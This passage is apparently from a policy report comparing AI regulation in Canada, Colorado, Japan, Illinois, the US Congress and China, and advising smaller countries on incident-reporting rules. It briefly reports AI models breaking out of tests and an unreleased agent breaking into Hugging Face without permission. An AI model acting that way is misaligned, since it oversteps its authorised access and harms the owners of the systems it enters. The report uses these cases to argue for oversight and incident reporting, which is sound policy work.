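The original bill did not define "high-impact", and critics complained that the government was asking Parliament to approve rules of unknown scope. In late 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed naming seven classes of use, including employment decisions, and adding duties for general-purpose systems. Both changes brought the bill closer to the EU's law.

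Canada's AI bill lapsed without being voted down on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. The government chose a different policy later that year, when Evan Solomon, the new minister for AI, said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. He did not rule out narrower rules, particularly on privacy, but he would not bring back the old bill unchanged.

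### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's 2024 law was the nearest American equivalent to the EU's high-risk rules. It covered "high-risk" systems that helped make consequential decisions about jobs, housing, credit or healthcare, and gave developers and deployers duties to prevent discrimination. The terms "high-risk" and "deployer" match the EU's, but "consequential decision" came from earlier American bills, and the focus on discrimination reflects US civil rights law.

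Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and then urged legislators for two years to revise it. Legislators first delayed its start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, before the original took effect, Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

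Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts that technology companies warned the law's costs would drive businesses away from the state. The federal government also put pressure on Colorado. President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws, and the Justice Department had challenged a provision on diversity. Colorado's attorney general had agreed not to enforce the law while the new one was pending.

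Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites the EU's agreement in May to postpone its high-risk rules as one sign of the worries about overregulation that led to the rewrite of Colorado's law. The delay probably mattered less than pressure from Washington and industry, but legislators who wanted to defend the original law could no longer point to a European deadline that summer.

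The new law drops the impact assessments but keeps the notice and documentation requirements. It also gives consumers rights when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision. If the Lyon firm's program ranks applicants in Denver, the applicants should be told about it and be able to question the result. The AI law no longer requires anyone to check for bias beforehand, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

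### Japan's refusal

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, contains no risk tiers, compulsory assessments or fines. It sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy and asks companies to cooperate. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and give advice, but it can punish someone only under another law.

Japan's government reasoned that the country was behind others in developing and using AI, and that existing laws and voluntary guidelines could deal with most of the harm. Polls had also shown that many Japanese people were uneasy about AI, and the government hoped that some official oversight would reassure them without discouraging investment. Japan therefore chose a different approach, although the EU's law was available as a model. Vietnam has since borrowed from both the EU and Japan.

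### Illinois and its audits

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Large developers must have an outside auditor check their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

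The auditor tests whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company with an undemanding framework can therefore pass easily.

Little of Illinois's frontier AI safety law comes from the EU's AI Act, which has no comparable audit requirement for models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York. New York had also passed an audit clause, but removed it after months of negotiations in which industry had great influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Cooley (2026) sees a parallel between the Illinois audits and those of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

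### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US federal proposals that would put a new regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
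| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required | Models must meet government standards |
| Distinctive feature | The least prescriptive | A licensing system | Limits on the growth of capabilities; liability for models' unintended actions |

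The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July with four co-sponsors from both parties. That version would have had the government license the verification organisations and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

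The MONITOR bill differs most sharply from the EU rules by requiring providers to get approval before they release a model, which the EU does not. This would protect the public better if the regulator can recognise a dangerous model, but it would delay useful models if the regulator is slow or short of experts. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

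SAFE would go beyond the EU in three other ways. Government evaluators would test models before a company uses them internally, not only before it sells them. This rule could cover a model like the unreleased prototype that broke into Hugging Face, though much would depend on whether a hacking test counts as internal deployment. The AI Act probably excludes such a model. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Finally, developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The Commission proposed an EU directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

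None of the proposals overrides stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The AI Act, by contrast, largely stops member states from adding restrictions.

FRONTIER's sponsors publicly justify it by citing American events, especially models breaking out of tests, rather than the European example. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, traces FRONTIER to an earlier 269-page American discussion draft. Published safety frameworks, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus among regulators, also have a source outside the EU. Sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write them, more than a year before the EU finished its Code.

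None of this is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment.

Under a voluntary accord with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls a month later, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code, accepted these terms. They are much looser than the Code because they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

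### China's rules for each type of service

China has no general AI law. Its internet regulator, usually with other ministries, instead writes rules for one kind of service at a time:

| In force from | Rules for |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos, set prices or assign deliveries |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", which includes face-swapping and cloned voices |
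| August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public |
| September 2025 | Labels on AI-made content |

In China, a shopping app with personalised offers and a chatbot has to follow several sets of rules at once. No set of rules covers hiring tools as a class, but the country's data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them.

Chinese companies face a stronger check before launch than most European ones. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, and for public chatbots registration works much like approval. The technical requirements also set pass marks, which the AI Act does not. In one test, at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more answers must be acceptable, and in another, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed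 to refuse. But many of the forbidden answers are political, so a high score reflects compliance with censorship rules as much as safety.

China's rules resemble EU law mostly on transparency. Both combine visible labels with hidden marks, but China's labelling rules took effect 11 months before the EU's. China's rules on recommendation algorithms came into force more than two years before the AI Act. Both governments had similar technical options for marking images, which explains the similarity at least as well as copying does.

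Writing separate rules lets China respond to a new product within months, without amending a long general law. It also leaves gaps between the categories. An agent that repairs a company's servers does not serve the public or make recommendations, so it could fall outside all four sets of rules.

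## What can another country use, and what must it have in place first?

A country can use the EU's disclosure rules and reporting forms almost at once. It needs trained assessors before it can require outside checks of high-risk systems, and technical specialists before it can test frontier models. The EU passed its rules first and is still building much of this capacity. The Council of the EU and Parliament acknowledged in the recitals of the Omnibus that delays in standards and national arrangements had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

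### What each part needs

| Part of the EU approach | What it needs in order to work | A realistic first step |
|---|---|---|
| Bans and disclosure duties | A regulator that handles complaints | Enact them |
| Checks before sale | Technical standards and accredited assessors | Accept assessments made for the EU |
| Testing of frontier models | Specialists, computing power and access to the models | Read other bodies' evaluations |
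| Reports from foreign developers | A market the developers want to keep, and secure channels | Ask for copies of EU documents |
| Incident reporting | A clear trigger, secure channels and staff who can respond | Enact a short national rule |

Outside checks depend on a testing body to examine the product and an accreditation body to confirm that the testing body is competent. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* lists international standards for testing, inspection and certification that could also apply to AI. A country whose laboratories already certify medical devices therefore has much of this structure, though its assessors would have to learn to test software that learns from data.

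They would also need technical standards for the AI systems themselves, and the European committees have not finished most of these. A country could avoid the EU's scheduling problem by starting the duties 12 months after the standards appear.

Market power is harder to acquire. The EU can fine a developer or cut off its access to the European market (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). A country that accounts for half a percent of a developer's sales can make the same threat, but the developer might find it cheaper to leave than to comply. Even the EU has had to wait for some products, such as Apple's new assistant. A smaller country is more likely to succeed if it asks for something that takes little work, such as a copy of a document the developer has already written for the AI Office. Its government can also refuse to buy from companies that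 don't cooperate.

Confidential reports need protection because they may explain how to get past a model's safeguards. The country needs an encrypted way to receive them, a small group of vetted readers, and a law that exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for not distinguishing between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to a regulator. Competitors can see published information, whereas a regulator has a legal duty to keep what it receives secret. The criticism applies less to signatories of the Code of Practice, who already send the AI Office unredacted Model Reports. A country writing its own law could still state that companies may not use trade secrecy to withhold information from the regulator, even where they may withhold it from the public.

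The EU has also launched an online tool that lets employees of AI companies report illegal conduct confidentially. Another country could set up a similar tool cheaply, but its employment law would not protect an engineer in San Francisco from being fired.

### How many people does it take?

In mid-2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission.

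Later figures are hard to reconcile. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers over frontier models. Three days later the Commission announced 38 additional staff, which could have brought the unit to 74. But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the New York Times still put the unit at about 40 in late September. The new staff may not have started by then, they may work in other units, or the counts may overlap.

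Many people who follow the Office consider 40 staff too few. Eight think tanks asked the Commission to expand the 36-person team to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article. In a November open letter, three civil-society groups and their co-signatories told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, according to the summary in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

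Testing needs many people, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a regulator tests one model for the Code's four specified risks, with five testers spending 20 days on each risk. That is 400 working days, or nearly two people's work for a year. Testing ten models a year would take about 18 people, and the regulator would need more staff to read Model Reports and investigate incidents.

A smaller country doesn't need proportionally fewer AI safety staff, because it has to evaluate the same models. The EU has roughly one AI safety official for every 11 million residents. At that ratio, a country of 20 million would have about two, too few to cover biological threats, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Most countries should therefore pool their testing or rely on other bodies' evaluations, and hire a few specialists who can judge whether those evaluations are sound.

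Those specialists also need legal powers. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of a closed meeting of 36 experts, warns that disclosure rules assume a regulator has the expertise to interpret what companies disclose and the authority to act on it. It concludes that regulators rarely have both in practice.

### Enacting, recognising or sharing

#### Enacting similar rules

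A country that enacts its own rules controls them and can enforce them in its own courts. It also has to pay for a regulator, and foreign companies have to comply with one more law. Enacting its own rules is worthwhile for local problems that nobody else will deal with, such as a hiring tool that discriminates against one of the country's minorities.

#### Recognising EU assessments

A government can accept an EU certificate or technical file on its own, without a treaty. This saves a company that already complies with EU law the cost of a second assessment.

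Getting the EU to accept the country's own assessments is harder, because Article 39 requires an agreement with the EU first. The country's testing bodies must also meet the same requirements as European bodies or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance", according to the European Commission's *Article 39* page. The European Commission's *Recital 127* page links this recognition to the EU's commitments under a World Trade Organization agreement on technical barriers to trade, and says the Commission should actively pursue recognition agreements.

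No mutual recognition agreement seems to cover the AI Act yet. The EU and Canada reached an agreement that covers AI standards at a meeting in Montreal, according to Digital Watch's *Canada-EU digital partnership expands cooperation on AI and security*. Common standards would make mutual recognition easier, but they don't by themselves let a Canadian laboratory certify a product for the EU.

Recognition agreements can also break down. In 2021 the EU declined to update its agreement with Switzerland on medical devices after wider political talks failed. Swiss manufacturers lost their easy access to the EU market and had to appoint representatives there, although their products were as safe as before.

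Recognising EU certificates would leave out many AI systems. Hiring tools and most other stand-alone high-risk systems have no outside certificate, so a foreign government could accept only the provider's own declaration. Frontier models have no certificate either. A facial-recognition system that works well on Europeans may make more mistakes in Vietnam or Peru, so the regulator there should still ask for test results on the local population.

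#### Sharing information

Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries when the exchange is necessary and complies with the relevant international and trade agreements. The other country must also have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU or the member state that guarantees adequate protection.

Under the article, authorities "may" exchange information, so a foreign regulator has no right to receive it. The article also refers to "regulatory authorities", which might exclude a research body without legal powers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A country that wants to receive warnings should therefore give the receiving agency a formal regulatory role and negotiate the arrangement in advance, because an attack could be over before an agreement is reached.

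No such arrangement for AI seems to be public. In the meantime, a country can ask the developer directly for its report, because Article 78 restricts what authorities do with a company's secrets but doesn't stop the company from sharing its own report with anyone.

For a country without a frontier developer, the best strategy is to share information about models and to recognize the EU certificates that products already carry. National legislation makes most sense for incidents and harmful local uses.

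### What would it cost?

The most detailed cost estimates come from a study that researchers prepared in 2021 for the Commission's impact assessment. They divided each duty into tasks, estimated the hours each task would take, and multiplied the hours by an average wage. For a high-risk system worth €170,000, the total was about €29,000, or 17% of the system's value, assuming the company wasn't already doing any of the required work.

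The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, then combined the 17% figure with forecasts of AI investment to predict that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the original study objected that the percentage applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of the total, and only to companies starting from nothing. Their objection is convincing because a careful developer already tests and documents its products.

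The larger cost for a small firm may be the quality management system, estimated at €193,000 or more, because the firm pays this no matter how many copies of its program it sells.

All these figures are forecasts based on a draft of the law. Nobody can yet measure the cost of full compliance, because the high-risk duties have not started. The estimates also don't cover other countries, where wages, market size and existing regulation may be very different.

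#### The case against copying

Fixed costs are especially damaging in small markets. Suppose a foreign supplier must spend €200,000 on separate paperwork for each jurisdiction. That is €100 per customer if it has 2,000 customers in the EU, but €4,000 per customer if it has 50 in a small country. The supplier might stop selling there, leaving local hospitals and employers with less choice. A local start-up would face the same costs without a large home market over which to spread them.

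Some of the Act's provisions also make little sense outside the EU. Its presumption of conformity depends on standards that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. One of the four harms in its definition of a serious incident is a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A country that copied the definition would have to refer to its own rights laws instead, and it might have none on automated decisions.

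The EU's difficulties strengthen this argument. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times described the Act as a former blueprint that had become a cautionary tale, with delayed rules and too few staff. A poorer country would probably have more trouble hiring experts than the EU does.

#### The case for shared formats

These objections are strongest against copying the whole Act and much weaker against using the same documents. If the small country accepted the supplier's EU file and asked only for a short annex on local test results, costing €10,000, each of the 50 customers would pay €200 instead of €4,000.

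Shared formats also help the regulator, whose staff could compare a report with those from other countries and would not have to design their own form. The EU keeps producing material that anyone can reuse. In November the Commission published a draft template for assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights, which is open for comment until 15 January 2027. A ministry in another country could adapt the final version for its own welfare agency without adopting the rest of the Act.

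Relying on European paperwork is risky, because a bad assessment would affect every country that accepts it. Governments should keep the right to demand new tests and to withdraw a product, even when its EU documents are in order.

### Drafting an incident rule

Imagine a country of 20 million people with hospitals, banks and software firms that use foreign models, but no frontier developer of its own. Its legislators want to learn quickly when AI causes serious harm there. They could adopt this rule:

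1. A developer must report if its model or system has probably contributed to a death, a serious injury, the loss of an essential service for more than 12 hours, or damage of more than €500,000 in the country.
2. It must also report if an agent it was running itself entered a computer system in the country without the owner's permission, even if the agent damaged nothing.
3. The first notice is due within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to suspect the connection, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger.
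4. The rule applies whether or not the developer has released the model.
5. Reports go to the national cybersecurity agency.
6. A developer that hides an incident or misleads the agency can be fined up to €1 million or 2% of its turnover in the country, whichever is higher.

The trigger uses facts that engineers and accountants can establish. It leaves out the EU's requirement that a disruption be irreversible, because a hospital that loses power for a day needs help even if the power comes back. It also leaves out California's test of whether a model was deceptive. Unauthorised access counts on its own, because it happened to Hugging Face and neither the EU's nor California's rules clearly cover it. The list omits discrimination because security experts are badly placed to judge it, and applicants can complain to the equality or data protection authority.

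The 72-hour deadline matches the one that applies in New York from January 2027, so the large American developers will already have staff preparing notices on that schedule. The first notice can be short. The agency should accept a copy of the developer's report to the AI Office as the full account, with an added page on the effects in the country.

The rule covers unreleased models only when they cause harm or enter a system in the country. The government could not realistically supervise laboratories in California, but it has a strong claim to know what happened to a computer on its own territory. If OpenAI's agents had also broken into a university there in July, the rule would have covered both GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased prototype.

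The developer may not know about an incident, or may not report it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected the attack before OpenAI did. The country should therefore add a question to the form that hospitals, banks and other organisations already use to report cyberattacks, asking whether an AI agent seems to have been involved. Aviation also benefits from having several sources. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US were reported to the aviation regulator. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff added details to many collision reports that others had already filed.

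A cybersecurity agency suits this role because it usually has secure channels, staff on duty at night and contacts at the organisations that attackers target. The work would occupy only about three people if 300 reports a year mentioned AI and each took two days to examine. A separate regulator should impose the fines, so that companies can speak more openly to the engineers trying to stop an attack. The agency should also accept voluntary reports of near misses, as The Future Society recommends, and the law should prevent the regulator from basing fines on them.

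The penalty is modest compared with the EU's, but the country could probably collect it. If a developer has worldwide turnover of €20 billion and local turnover of €30 million, an EU-style fine of 3% of that worldwide turnover could reach €600 million, 20 times its annual turnover in the country. The developer would probably leave instead of paying. A fine of €1 million is small enough to pay, and the government could add pressure by excluding the company from public contracts until it reports.

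A company with no local customers, staff or assets could ignore the rule, and the country would then need help from the EU or the company's home government.

### Could an international system do this instead?

In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as who was harmed and what the system was doing. The framework gives countries a shared vocabulary but doesn't require anyone to report. The country in the example could use it to design its form, but would still need its own law to make reporting mandatory. The OECD also runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news articles, according to Wei and Heim. The monitor therefore misses incidents that the press hasn't covered.

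The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 comes closer to what the country needs. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web. The signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers involved in the summer's incidents. But the text sets no deadlines, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. A national rule would set a deadline for alerts and also apply to developers that did not sign.

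Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A framework that included nearly every country could apply more widely than any EU law, and small states would have a say in writing it. But it could take far longer than a year, because governments would have to agree on who may inspect a laboratory and then ratify the agreement.

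Some governments are trying to move faster in smaller groups. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed their initiative. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The EU supports the Finnish-Norwegian plan and is pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. According to the Financial Times article that Uuk summarises, the Trump administration opposes international regulation, but European officials hope that the Democrats' victory in the November congressional elections will make an agreement more likely.

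A monitoring body could employ the specialists that a country of 20 million can't afford, but it would still depend on national laws to make companies hand over information. Legislators who pass an incident-reporting rule now should let the government replace the rule's reporting form with an international one later, without a new vote in parliament.
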